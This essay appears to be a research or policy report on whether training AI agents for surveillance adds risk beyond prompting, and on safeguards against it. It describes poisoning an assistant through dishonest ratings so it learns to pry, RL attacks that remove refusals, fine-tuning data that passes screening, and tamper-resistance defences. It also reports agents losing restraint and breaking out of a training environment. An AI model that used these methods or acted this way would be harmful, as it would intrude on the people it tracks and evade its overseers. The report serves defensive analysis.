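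A narrower attack would be much harder to see. If it affected only requests about one subject, which made up 1% of all conversations, the overall average would fall from 0.8 to about 0.798. General tests might not reveal it either, since the poisoned models in Hillel and colleagues' experiments did about as well as before on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that attacks which reverse people's preferences can be limited by their reliance on trigger phrases, which a defender may detect. The misleading notes in *OEP* would contain no trigger phrase or false statement for a filter to find.

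The attacker also has to receive the information. If dishonest ratings teach an assistant to ask who lives in a user's home, the answers go to the company that runs the assistant. That may be enough for someone who wants to embarrass the company. But Ben would learn nothing about his former partner unless he could also get into the company's records or the assistant passed what it had learned to other users. A vote can only make a reply from the assistant more or less likely, whereas planted instructions could in principle specify both what an agent should collect and where to send it.

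## How the risk differs from misuse of capable software

Instead of training an agent, Ben could describe his former partner to an ordinary commercial model and ask it to search for her. If that works nearly as well, the harmful training adds little to the danger. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a system adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Comparing the harm with and without the harmful training, while keeping the person, target, model and tools the same, gives a rough estimate of how much that training adds. For REVERSE, the small model that learned to locate photographs, about three-quarters of the successes in locating a photograph to within 25 km remain without the training. For gpt-oss in biology, the result depends on whether removing refusals counts as harmful training.

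### What agents can do without harmful training

The best evidence on finding people comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents descriptions of people who post on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and asked the agents to identify them. The agents ran on existing models with web search and written instructions, but no special training. They correctly identified 226 of 338 users (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name in 86 (the published counts add up to 337). Of the names they gave, 90% were correct. Each profile cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

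These agents had been trained, though not for harm. Anyone who misuses a commercial model benefits from the ordinary training in search and tool use that its developer gave it. The removal test takes away only training that someone added for a harmful purpose.

The test profiles were easier to identify than most real ones. The researchers needed known identities to check the answers, so they chose users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model then removed names, links and account handles from the descriptions, but left in employers, interests and the names of people the user knew. Somebody who links to a public CV is not trying to hide, and has probably written more freely about work and home than a person with something to fear. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agents identified 25% to 52% of the users, and 72% to 90% of the names they gave were correct.

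Easy profiles also make the agents' guesses look more reliable than they would be for other people. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should stay the same for other people, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often. If so, the agents would again name the wrong person for about 7.4% of users. Among 1,000 people who are harder to find, they might name only 100 correctly and 74 wrongly, so about 57% of the names would be correct. The wrong names do harm too, because someone like Ben might turn up at a stranger's door.

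Lermen and colleagues also tried the agents on people who had not revealed who they were. Anthropic, an AI company, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers ran the agents on 33 who had discussed their past research, and judged that the agents identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. The agents refused or gave no name for the other 22. Nobody can fully verify these matches, and the sample is small, but an attacker could probably expect a success rate closer to 27% than 67%.

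Ben already knows his former partner's name, but he may want to find accounts she uses under a different one. Lermen and colleagues also tested this, using a system built from publicly available models. The system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, again with direct identifiers removed. When it was set to answer only if very confident, so that 99% of its answers were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1% at the same accuracy. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer, since the system found only 36.0% with less reasoning. General improvements in models therefore make people easier to find even if nobody trains a model for that purpose.

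Every person in that test had an account to find. In a separate test on Reddit users, the researchers estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, their system would still find about 9% of those accounts while keeping 90% of its answers correct. An attacker can therefore partly make up for difficult targets by accepting fewer answers.

### What people have tried to do with ChatGPT

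OpenAI regularly publishes reports on accounts it has banned. In the surveillance cases, people mostly used ChatGPT to plan or promote a tool that would run elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to debug its code. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese security services. The code most often specified a small open-weight Llama model for the analysis. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the code.

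Later that year, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. Another user asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give warning when people labelled high-risk and Uyghur-related travelled. Neither used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a request that went slightly further, for the concept of a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons". The model replied with general advice on storing data and offered no ideas for collecting it.

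One ChatGPT user asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the model returned only public information, which did not contain either answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes users who looked up American journalists and the locations of federal offices, and drafted flattering emails offering officials and policy analysts paid consulting work. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone had replied.

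The most serious claims in the same report come from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on operations against the government's critics. These described 300 operators in one province and the use of AI, mostly open-weight models run on the teams' own computers, to monitor and profile people. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the harassment described, but could not confirm the claims about the models. The user had also asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

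OpenAI does not describe anyone training a model to gather information in any of these cases. People who apparently had state backing used general-purpose models unmodified, which suggests they saw no need for special training. However, OpenAI can observe only its own service, and it calls its 2025 findings on Chinese government use a limited snapshot. An organisation that had trained a private model would have little reason to use that service. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, a later report concerns Russian and Iranian influence operations, so it does not fill this gap.

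### When no request looks suspicious

The removal test measures how much harm remains, but training could also change how the harm happens and who can stop it. Someone who thinks training matters could point to six such differences, starting with where the harmful purpose is recorded.

A person who misuses an ordinary agent usually has to tell it what to do. If Ben asks a commercial model to find a woman who has moved away from him, the model may refuse and the company may notice. If he instead trains an agent by rewarding it for finding people, he no longer has to tell it what to do and can just enter a name or a photograph. Anna might enter the same thing when looking for an heir, so the input alone doesn't show that Ben's purpose is harmful.

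People can already hide their purpose without training anything, which weakens this argument. Lermen and colleagues' system divides its work into summarising, searching and ranking, which customers request every day for innocent reasons, and the researchers doubt that companies could detect it. When OpenAI's models refused hackers' openly malicious requests, the hackers asked for pieces of code that looked harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere. The company therefore looks for patterns in users' behaviour rather than relying on single requests. If someone runs a model at home, nobody else sees what they type, whether they trained the model or downloaded it.

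This reply does not work when the user is innocent. An employer might train an assistant to draw out employees' complaints and report them, or dishonest ratings might teach a public assistant to pry. The users ask only for help with letters and travel, so there is no harmful request to find, even one split into parts. The employer could get a similar result by giving an ordinary model a secret written instruction. But an inspector who found that instruction could read it, and could discover a trained habit only by watching what the assistant does.

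### Methods that nobody wrote down

A programmer can read a web scraper's code to see which pages it visits and what information it copies from them. A trained agent's method is instead spread across millions or billions of parameters, and the trainer may never have thought of it. Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there were no adequate ways to verify that such a system is safe and reliable, even after its parameters have been frozen.

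The methods can also go beyond gathering information. Whittlestone and colleagues repeat an example in which a system predicts a company's bankruptcy, and the prediction causes the bankruptcy by frightening away stakeholders. They also discuss Stuart Russell's suggestion that social media algorithms built to get more clicks ended up changing people's preferences to make them more predictable. A system rewarded for predicting what people will do next could likewise raise its score by influencing them, which its trainer might neither want nor notice.

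But a prompted language model does not come with a list of methods either. If Ben asks one in plain English to find someone, it chooses its own searches. Its queries are at least in ordinary words, so a log of them may be easier to understand than a scraper's code. Training adds a habit that can persist when the instructions change. As happened with the search agents that lost restraint during harmless training, such a habit may appear only in the queries, so an inspector would have to read those as well as the conversation.

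### Adapting to defences

Whittlestone and colleagues cite a 2018 warning by Brundage, Avin and others that attackers could use reinforcement learning to compare many approaches and find the one that best evades security tools. An agent could be trained the same way to collect information from a website that tries to block automated visitors. Each block would lower the agent's score, so training would move it towards methods that got through.

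People adapt to defences too. After internet users began to treat long dashes as a sign of AI writing, one of the scam networks in OpenAI's October 2025 report asked ChatGPT to leave them out. Companies that sell spyware look for new ways into a phone when its manufacturer fixes the old ones. A learning system might adapt faster, but it needs many attempts, and each attempt on a live service gives the defender a chance to notice. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 attempts to improve, and a website closes any account after ten suspicious ones. The attacker would use up 1,000 accounts, and the website's owner would almost certainly notice.

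If the attacker has a private copy of the defence, the same practice takes only computing time and alerts nobody. Learning therefore helps most against security software that anyone can buy, and much less against a service whose defences stay on its own computers. The agent also stops learning when the trainer freezes its parameters, although it can still try another route within a task. The evidence so far is not alarming, since practice on security puzzles barely improved gpt-oss at network attacks. Whittlestone and colleagues note that defenders could also use reinforcement learning, and they leave open which side would gain more.

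### Practice on real people and the demand for data

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Whittlestone and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that must not learn about pedestrians by hitting them. For an agent that gathers personal information, even successful attempts can do harm. If a trainer used 500 real people as practice targets at each step, 100 steps would intrude on up to 50,000 people, most of whom the trainer had no interest in. Someone who prompts an ordinary agent can go straight to the intended target.

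A trainer can avoid most of this harm by having the system practise on stored or simulated material. REVERSE learned mainly from existing photographs, and the interviewing system RPS learned from conversations with a simulated defendant. In 2021, Whittlestone and colleagues warned that good simulations need enormous amounts of data and often produce systems that do badly in the real world, but search agents trained on stored pages have since worked reasonably well on the live web. Trainers can therefore mostly choose whether training causes harm, and those who want to avoid attention have a selfish reason to use simulation. Simulation spares bystanders, but it also removes the complaints and strange traffic that might have exposed the project.

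Learning systems need data, however, and Whittlestone and colleagues worry about surveillance by cities that install more sensors to supply them and by companies that infer sensitive facts about their users. Data that a city collects to manage its resources could later help the police or the people who track immigrants. Whittlestone and colleagues expect groups that already face discrimination to suffer most. The removal test doesn't capture this harm, because the harm comes from building the system and occurs even if nobody misuses the result.

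Harmful training is less clearly to blame. Companies were collecting personal data for advertising long before they trained search agents, and Search-R1 needed only public questions and an old copy of Wikipedia. A developer with a good purpose also creates the demand for data that Whittlestone and colleagues describe, so their argument applies to reinforcement learning in general. They accept that better simulations and more efficient learning would reduce the pressure to collect data, although live data would still be valuable for systems that keep learning. But while these advances could reduce surveillance by large organisations, they would also make training possible for small groups with little data or computing power, some of which would misuse it.

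### Who is responsible

Someone who prompts an agent to find a former partner chooses both the target and the purpose. Training can divide these choices among several people. For example, one company might train an assistant, another might give it to its customers, and strangers might influence it through their ratings. If the assistant then asks intrusive questions, each of them can blame the others.

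In the earlier example, 301 dishonest ratings of each response were enough to teach the assistant to pry. Suppose 400 people each rated both responses dishonestly. If any one of them had not taken part, the assistant would still have learned to pry, so each can truthfully say it would have happened anyway. Most people would still hold them responsible as a group, particularly if they had planned it together.

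Responsibility for the misuse of ordinary software can also be divided. Spyware has a maker and a customer, and sometimes a dealer between them. The monitoring tool in OpenAI's February 2025 report involved its sellers, their supposed clients, and Meta, which developed the Llama model named in the code. There was no sign of harmful training. If one of the people involved meant harm, the involvement of others does not excuse that person. Learning makes responsibility harder to assign when nobody meant harm. For example, a developer might weaken a model's restraint by training it on harmless questions, and a user might then make a careless request that the original model would have declined. The developer never chose that behaviour, and the user had no reason to expect it.

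### A scraper, spyware and a hired investigator

Older ways of gathering information share many of these features:

| | Who chooses the method | What happens when something blocks it | Whether it can refuse | What another target costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper | The programmer | The programmer rewrites it | No | Very little |
| Commercial spyware | The company that makes it | The company updates it | No, but the company can refuse to sell it | Whatever the company charges |
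| Hired investigator | The investigator | The investigator tries something else | Yes | Hours of paid work |
| Prompted agent | The model, following written instructions | The model may try something else | Often | A few dollars |
| Agent trained for harm | The model, as the reward has shaped it | The model may try something else, and more training can make the change last | Seldom, if training removed its refusals | A few dollars, once the training is paid for |

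The closest comparison to a trained agent is a human investigator, who also works out how to find someone, changes approach when one fails, and follows no code that an inspector could read. Lermen and colleagues point out that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the lower price. People who posted under invented names used to be fairly safe because investigators' time was expensive and went to the most valuable targets. An investigator can also become suspicious of a client, turn down the job, or give evidence in court.

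Spyware differs in a way that matters more to the victim, because it reads messages and locations on their phone, which a search agent cannot access. If Ben could get it onto his former partner's phone, he would learn more from it than from the best search agent. A fair removal test has to compare the trained agent with the best of these alternatives, including spyware and the investigator.

The largest change in the table came with capable agents, before anyone trained one for harm. A prompted agent is already as flexible as an investigator and almost as cheap as a scraper. Harmful training most clearly adds compliance with harmful requests, and Ben can download a model that already complies.

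### Whether prompting is enough

The strongest case that the marginal risk is small rests on economics as well as on Lermen and colleagues' results. Suppose $10,000 of training would raise an agent's success rate from 67% to 80%, and each attempt costs $4. The cost of each person found would fall from about $5.97 to $5.00, so the trainer would have to find more than 10,000 people to recover the money. Ben, who wants to find one person, would do better to spend a few more dollars on prompting or wait for the next general-purpose model. A security service that monitors a whole population could recover the cost, but the ones in OpenAI's reports apparently used models that other people had built. On this view, a government worried about surveillance should pay attention to what ordinary models can do, and harmful training is a distraction.

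The opposing argument is that marginal risk depends on which alternatives remain available. Write $H_T$ for the share of people that the trained agent finds and $H_A$ for the share that the best available alternative finds. Then training adds

$$\Delta = H_T - H_A.$$

With the figures above, the difference is 80% − 67%, or 13 percentage points. If companies learned to stop nine out of ten such attempts on their models, prompting would find only about 7% of the targets and the difference would grow to 73 points, although the trained agent would be no better than before. A measurement taken while prompting is easy would therefore understate how much training could matter later. Successful safeguards would also push determined people towards private models, whose reward and requests no outsider sees. The campaign against Takaichi fits this pattern, since a refusal did not stop it.

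That campaign is weaker support than it seems. OpenAI couldn't see it because the user carried it out elsewhere, and nothing suggests that anyone had trained a model for it. The calculation also leaves out downloaded models that no longer refuse harmful requests. If such a model finds 60% of the targets when prompted, blocking every commercial model raises the difference only from 13 points to 20. Safeguards on commercial models would make harmful training more attractive mainly where open-weight models lag well behind.

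On present evidence, the first argument is stronger when a person wants to find somebody, because prompting works often enough and the ways of avoiding detection don't depend on training. The second is more convincing for systems that collect information from unsuspecting users, because nobody needs to make a harmful request and the behavior is not written down anywhere. The evidence for that case is thinner, since no experiment has yet trained such a system and tested whether an inspector could find the behavior.

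### Evidence that would separate the two views

To test directly whether prompting is enough, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to let an open-weight model look for them. One version of the model would receive only instructions, another would also have its refusals removed, and a third would be trained to find people. All three would have the same tools and budget. If the version trained to find people did little better than the one without refusals, that would support the view that prompting is enough. The volunteers should include people who have tried to stay anonymous, because the easy profiles in Lermen and colleagues' study leave less room for training to help.

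The experiment would have to be fairly large. With 338 people in each group and a starting success rate of 67%, researchers could reliably detect a gain of about ten percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain, they would need about 1,300 people in each group, or fewer if every version searched for the same people.

The claim about detection needs a separate test. Researchers could mix records from the three versions with records of innocent searches and ask inspectors to pick out the harmful ones. Some inspectors would see only the users' requests, and others would see every query the agent sent. If training hides the purpose, inspectors who see only the requests should do worse on the trained version than on the prompted ones. If inspectors who see every query catch all three versions equally well, the evidence is still in the queries, even if training has removed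 it from the requests. A similar trial could compare how often inspectors find an assistant's hidden habit of asking personal questions when the habit comes from training and when it comes from a written instruction.

To test claims about adaptation, researchers would need to change the defence partway through the experiment. They would present the same new obstacle to a frozen agent and one that keeps learning, then count how many attempts each needed to get past it and how many of those attempts the defender noticed.

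Outside the laboratory, the most informative discovery would be an organisation that had trained its own agent to gather information when it could have prompted an existing one. Its records might show what it had tried first and why that was not good enough. If no such organisation turned up in seized computers, leaked files or court cases, that would be some evidence that people with harmful aims don't think the training is worth the effort. Finding none in OpenAI's reports is much weaker evidence, because a private model would not appear there.

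## Safeguards on training

Safeguards inside the training process can help honest developers guard against accidents and interference from outsiders. A company that trains a search agent on harmless questions has good reason to include them, and so does the owner of an assistant whose users might rate it dishonestly. But someone who trains his own agent to gather information for harmful ends will leave out any safeguard that gets in his way. To stop him, the company that sells him fine-tuning or the developer whose model he downloads has to act first.

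### Limits in the objective

A designer can subtract a charge from the reward for each intrusive question, but the right size of the charge depends on how much the answer is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a limit instead. The designer defines a cost as well as a reward, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward while its average cost stays within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

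Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$ of a task, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over tasks when the system follows the policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit.

If each intrusive question counts as 1 toward an average limit of 0.05 per task, the learner that earned 0.6 by guessing and 0.9 by asking first can ask in only 5% of tasks. Its average reward is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615. If a right choice earns 10 instead of 1, asking raises the average reward by 3 instead of 0.3. A fixed penalty of 0.35 then no longer deters the learner, but the limit still holds it to 5% of tasks.

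A common way to enforce the limit is with a charge that changes during training. The algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost, and after each round it sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\big),$$

where $\hat C$ is the average cost in that round and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. The charge rises while the learner is over the limit and falls while it is under. In the example it settles near 0.3 when a right choice earns 1, and near 3.9 when it earns 10, because at those values asking and guessing are equally good. The designer doesn't have to work out either number.

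The designer still has to decide what counts as intrusive and find a way to measure it in every attempt. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of intrusive questions. A measured average of 0.05 intrusive questions per attempt then means a true average of 0.0625. Training can widen this gap, because the system earns the full reward for any intrusive question the classifier misses. If one wording always escapes the classifier, the system can use it every time without raising the measured average. Scoring each question separately also misses facts that are dangerous only in combination, so the score has to depend on everything the system has already collected.

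A classifier can also be too strict. Mu, Helyar and colleagues warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a model may become overly cautious if the people who label its safety data lack precise instructions. They add that developers may have to pay for new labels as models and their uses change.

A limit on the average also leaves the learner free to choose where to intrude. A limit of 0.05 intrusive questions per task allows 500 over 10,000 tasks, and the learner gets the most reward by asking them where the answers are most useful. For an agent that traces people, the most useful answers may be about those who have tried hardest to hide. A designer could set a separate limit for each person, or have ordinary software block certain lookups.

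The remedies for search agents that had lost restraint are the best evidence that changing the objective works, but they used fixed penalties and rewards and did not test limits. A limit could also protect an assistant from dishonest ratings, if the users who give the ratings do not also supply the measurements used to enforce it. For example, if the limit for a personal question were 5% of conversations, the assistant would not ask it more often than that, however highly attackers rated it.

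### Invented people and trustworthy feedback

A developer can fill a practice environment with fictional people, so that an agent's mistakes intrude on no real person. Intrusions are also easier to measure there, because the developer wrote every page and knows which facts are private and which ones the task needs. An agent learning to book flights could practise among planted pages about the customer's relatives, and each visit to one would count as one intrusion, with no need for a classifier. The developer could also use these pages to test whether harmless training makes an agent look up private facts that nobody requested.

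The agent would only practice avoiding the kinds of private page that the developer thought of. Skill at searching carries over from stored pages to the live web, but restraint might not. The environment keeps real people from being used as practice targets, but Ben could still train his agent on invented people and then use it to look for a real one.

Training on stored web pages gives some protection against corrupted feedback, because outsiders cannot change the pages during training and the developer can check them beforehand. However, any malicious page that the check misses will stay in the collection. The environment must also be properly isolated, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows.

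An assistant that learns from its users needs real ratings, and its owner can check them against ratings from trusted people. In the earlier example, attackers who supply 25% of the ratings lower the average for a plain answer from 0.8 to 0.6. Suppose trusted raters score 100 such answers and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of their ratings will usually fall within 0.06 of the true average, so a gap of 0.2 would be easy to detect. If the attack affects only a subject that makes up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will include only about one conversation on it. The owner would have to sample each subject separately, which takes many more trusted ratings.

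Checking the ratings helps only if they are flawed. The search agents that lost restraint had learned from accurate scores on ordinary questions, so checking those scores would not have revealed a problem.

### What a fine-tuning company can inspect

A company that sells fine-tuning can examine a customer's materials before training starts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer uploads questions and defines a grader that scores each answer, while OpenAI runs the training and hosts the resulting model. OpenAI screens the training and test files automatically and offers this kind of training only for o4-mini, a model from 2025.

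OpenAI opened the service to verified organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds that customers could not use people, other companies' models or fine-tuned models as graders, and that OpenAI moderated the service by default. These rules keep the whole reward where OpenAI can examine it.

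OpenAI is now closing the service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other companies still offer RL fine-tuning. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) name Amazon and Thinking Machines in *TOKEN BUNCHER*.

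Screening a customer's training data reveals less in reinforcement learning (RL) than in supervised fine-tuning. To teach a model harmful answers by example, a customer must upload those answers, whereas in RL the customer uploads only questions and a way of scoring, and the model writes the answers itself. Openly harmful questions would still reveal the customer's intent. But a customer who wants a system that locates people could upload photographs with a grader that measures the distance between the model's guess and the true location. Customers with harmless and harmful purposes would submit the same files, and neither the photographs nor the grader would show whom they meant to look for.

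An honest customer can also pass every check and still end up with a less restrained model without noticing. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that even mixing harmful examples into a training file for another task hardly changed the model's accuracy on that task, so testing only that task would not reveal the damage. To detect it, the company would have to test the finished model on harmful requests and, for a search agent, read its queries as well as its replies.

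*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) adds that filters can miss harmful examples that a customer has reworded, and that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a company from inspecting everything. For reasons like these, some researchers change the training itself. The method in *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts the model so that harmful examples have little effect at the start of fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it uses what the model learned in safety training to give less weight to examples that appear harmful. This suits a mostly harmless file that contains some harmful examples. However, the method was designed for fixed examples, and Ben's photographs would not appear harmful.

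### Models built to resist harmful training

Ben can avoid these companies by downloading an open-weight model and training it himself. Any protection then has to be built into the parameters before he downloads them. Most earlier defences of this kind protect against supervised fine-tuning, where each training example fixes the words the model should produce. A developer can therefore simulate how an attack would change the parameters and adjust the model to resist it. In reinforcement learning, how the parameters change depends on which of the model's own answers score well, so an attack is much harder to simulate.

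Feng and colleagues compared attacks that use reinforcement learning (RL) with attacks that train on examples, testing both on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the RL attack, the model answered harmful requests and a second model scored how harmful each reply was. Before the attack, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave harmful replies to 5.8% of the requests in StrongREJECT. After RL, it gave them to 78.6%, while its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell only from 89.4% to 89.2%. The most harmful version trained on examples reached 68.1%, but its mathematics score dropped to 49.4%. A version trained more gently on examples kept most of its mathematical ability but gave harmful replies to only 30.0% of the requests.

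RL therefore gave the attacker a model that was more capable and more likely to give harmful replies. The advantage was smaller for Ministral-8B, where gentle training on examples made 69.0% of replies harmful, compared with 83.7% for RL, and did not reduce performance in school mathematics.

They then ran the RL attack on protected copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last two columns show how useful each copy was before the attack:

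| Defence | Harmful replies before attack | Harmful replies after attack | School mathematics | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 98.4% |
| RepNoise | 1.9% | 75.4% | 77.0% | 44.4% |
| CTRAP | 0.0% | 68.7% | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Booster | 0.0% | 57.2% | 69.0% | 75.6% |
| SEAM | 6.1% | 71.9% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.0% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

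The first four defences, all designed for training on examples, lost their effect within 50 steps of RL. They had also made the model noticeably worse at ordinary work.

TokenBuncher, Feng and colleagues' own defence, takes away the variety in replies that RL depends on. A language model gives every possible next word $v$ a probability $p(v)$, and the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

measures how evenly it spreads them. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. If a model answers a harmful request with the same refusal every time, all its attempts earn the same reward and RL has nothing to reinforce. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, is at most a constant times the square root of the average entropy. Cutting the entropy to a hundredth therefore cuts this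 maximum to a tenth.

They first tried directly lowering the entropy of the model's replies to a collection of harmful requests. An RL attack on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still raised its rate of harmful replies to 42.5%, because some requests outside the collection continued to produce varied answers. They then used RL for the defence as well. The model generates several replies to each harmful request and receives a higher reward for those with lower entropy. On ordinary requests, it loses reward for departing from its original behaviour.

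A second part of the defence makes an attack damage the model. For each word of a refusal, the model is trained to give that word a 99% probability and to spread the other 1% randomly over the rest of the vocabulary. An attack that makes the refusal less likely then also makes random words more likely, so the model's replies become gibberish.

The defence worked across the three models and four RL algorithms. After the attacks, protected models gave harmful replies to at most 1.9% of requests on two tests, compared with 43% to 86% for unprotected models. The 24 published scores for protected models average 0.6%, whereas Feng and colleagues report 0.28%. On questions that required expert knowledge for an openly malicious purpose, protected models scored 3% to 11% after an attack, and unprotected models scored 41% to 65%. A protected model could still learn mathematics through RL, and it resisted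 a harmful RL attack afterwards.

Feng and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the defence. Longer training, more random sampling and a reward for higher entropy all left harmful replies at about 3% or less. Setting harmful requests in invented scenarios and role play raised the rate to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defence fixed the weakness, but developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. An attacker who first trained the model on examples could also bring back harmful behaviour, though the model lost some general ability.

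TokenBuncher has a more serious weakness against a trainer like Ben. It works on requests that look harmful, and Feng and colleagues deliberately left the model able to learn from ordinary ones. Ben's training questions would look ordinary, so he could probably train a protected model to locate photographs. The main experiments also did not use search tools, so they do not show whether a protected model would refuse in its reply and still send harmful queries.

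*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) extends the older approach. Its method, PATCHER, simulates a long attack on the model and records the total change in the parameters. It then trains the model to stay safe with that change added, reusing the same change for many training steps to save computing time. How well this worked depended on the attack data. In one test, an attack produced harmful replies 18.2% of the time with PATCHER and 56.0% with ordinary safety training, but when the attacker used a different collection of examples, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. PATCHER is also designed for attackers who train on examples, so these results do not show whether it would withstand RL.

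Some tests of such defences are very small. Akram and colleagues combined two earlier methods and found that the combination produced the least harmful content, but one of the methods on its own preserved more refusals. They used ten prompts and ran each version once, so the best refusal rate, 50%, was five refusals.

In their review of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues are cautious about the whole approach. Designers often report that their defences survive thousands of harmful examples, but even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps in other researchers' tests. Feng and colleagues' longest attack using only RL ran for 500 steps, and they warn against treating TokenBuncher as a complete solution. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars more.

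Search creates a further difficulty because an agent can look up what it does not know. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a suitable text. One existing method for removing knowledge from a model prevented this, but only until someone tampered with the model. Casper and colleagues know of no defence that survives tampering. They think a model ignorant of a subject might also be worse at searching for information about it, as people are, but they had found no direct test of this in large models.

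### Testing before an irreversible release

If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss this way, because people would keep the copies they had downloaded.

Suppose a flaw does the same amount of harm every month and the developer discovers it after two months. If the model is hosted, the developer can fix it then, and the flaw does two months of harm. If people have downloaded the model and keep using the flawed version for two years, the flaw does twelve times as much harm, and finding it early makes little difference. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason to look for flaws before release, and to test the model with the kinds of changes an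 attacker might make.

Such a test should include reinforcement learning, since Feng and colleagues found it more dangerous than training on examples. The test should also give the model search tools and check its queries. Casper and colleagues note that attackers can weaken a model's safety in other ways, such as removing parts of its network or merging it with another model, and that researchers have not settled which attacks a developer needs to try. A test can only use the methods and data available at the time, so its result is a minimum estimate of what attackers may later achieve.

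Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned filtering the training data for safety, but only gpt-oss reported tests of harmful fine-tuning. None mentioned a staged release or training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have taken these steps without reporting them.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model on its own servers, perhaps with fine-tuning, and watches what customers do with it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer would usually leave the fine-tuning data unrestricted at this stage to see realistic misuse. The developer can also publish most of the model and keep some layers on its own servers, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Both arrangements can reveal problems while the developer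 can still respond, but an attacker can wait for the full release.

Whether to withhold a model also depends on what people can already download. Casper and colleagues value open-weight models because they allow independent safety research, and consider it unclear how much risk they add beyond that of closed models. Withholding one more search agent would hardly hinder Ben if he can download a similar one. Withholding a model would matter much more if it gave far better help with dangerous biology than any model people could already download.

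## Safeguards on use, and the law

Once Ben has a trained agent on his own computer, no developer can take it back. The agent still depends on things that belong to other people, such as search engines, websites and the photographs his former partner posts, and Ben is still subject to the law. However, many safeguards on use are designed for agents run by a company.

### Limits on tools and data

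Ordinary software carries out a model's searches and page requests, so an employer can let a travel assistant reach airlines and hotels and block everything else. No habit the model learned in training will get it past the block. The assistant could still ask staff personal questions, because it doesn't need a tool for conversation. To make those questions harmless, the employer would also have to keep the answers from reaching anyone else.

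Usage limits protect populations better than individuals. If a people-finding service allowed each customer 20 searches a day, one customer would need almost seven years to profile a town of 50,000 people, but only one search to profile a particular person.

Ben chooses the tools on his own machine, so the only remaining limits are those their suppliers set. A search engine can refuse automated queries, and a database of addresses can ask customers why they want one. Such limits would achieve little for photographs, because the REVERSE model was nearly as accurate before it learned to use tools. Agents that identify people from their writing depend much more on search, but Ben could run the queries by hand in a browser and paste in the results.

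### Records, identification and account bans

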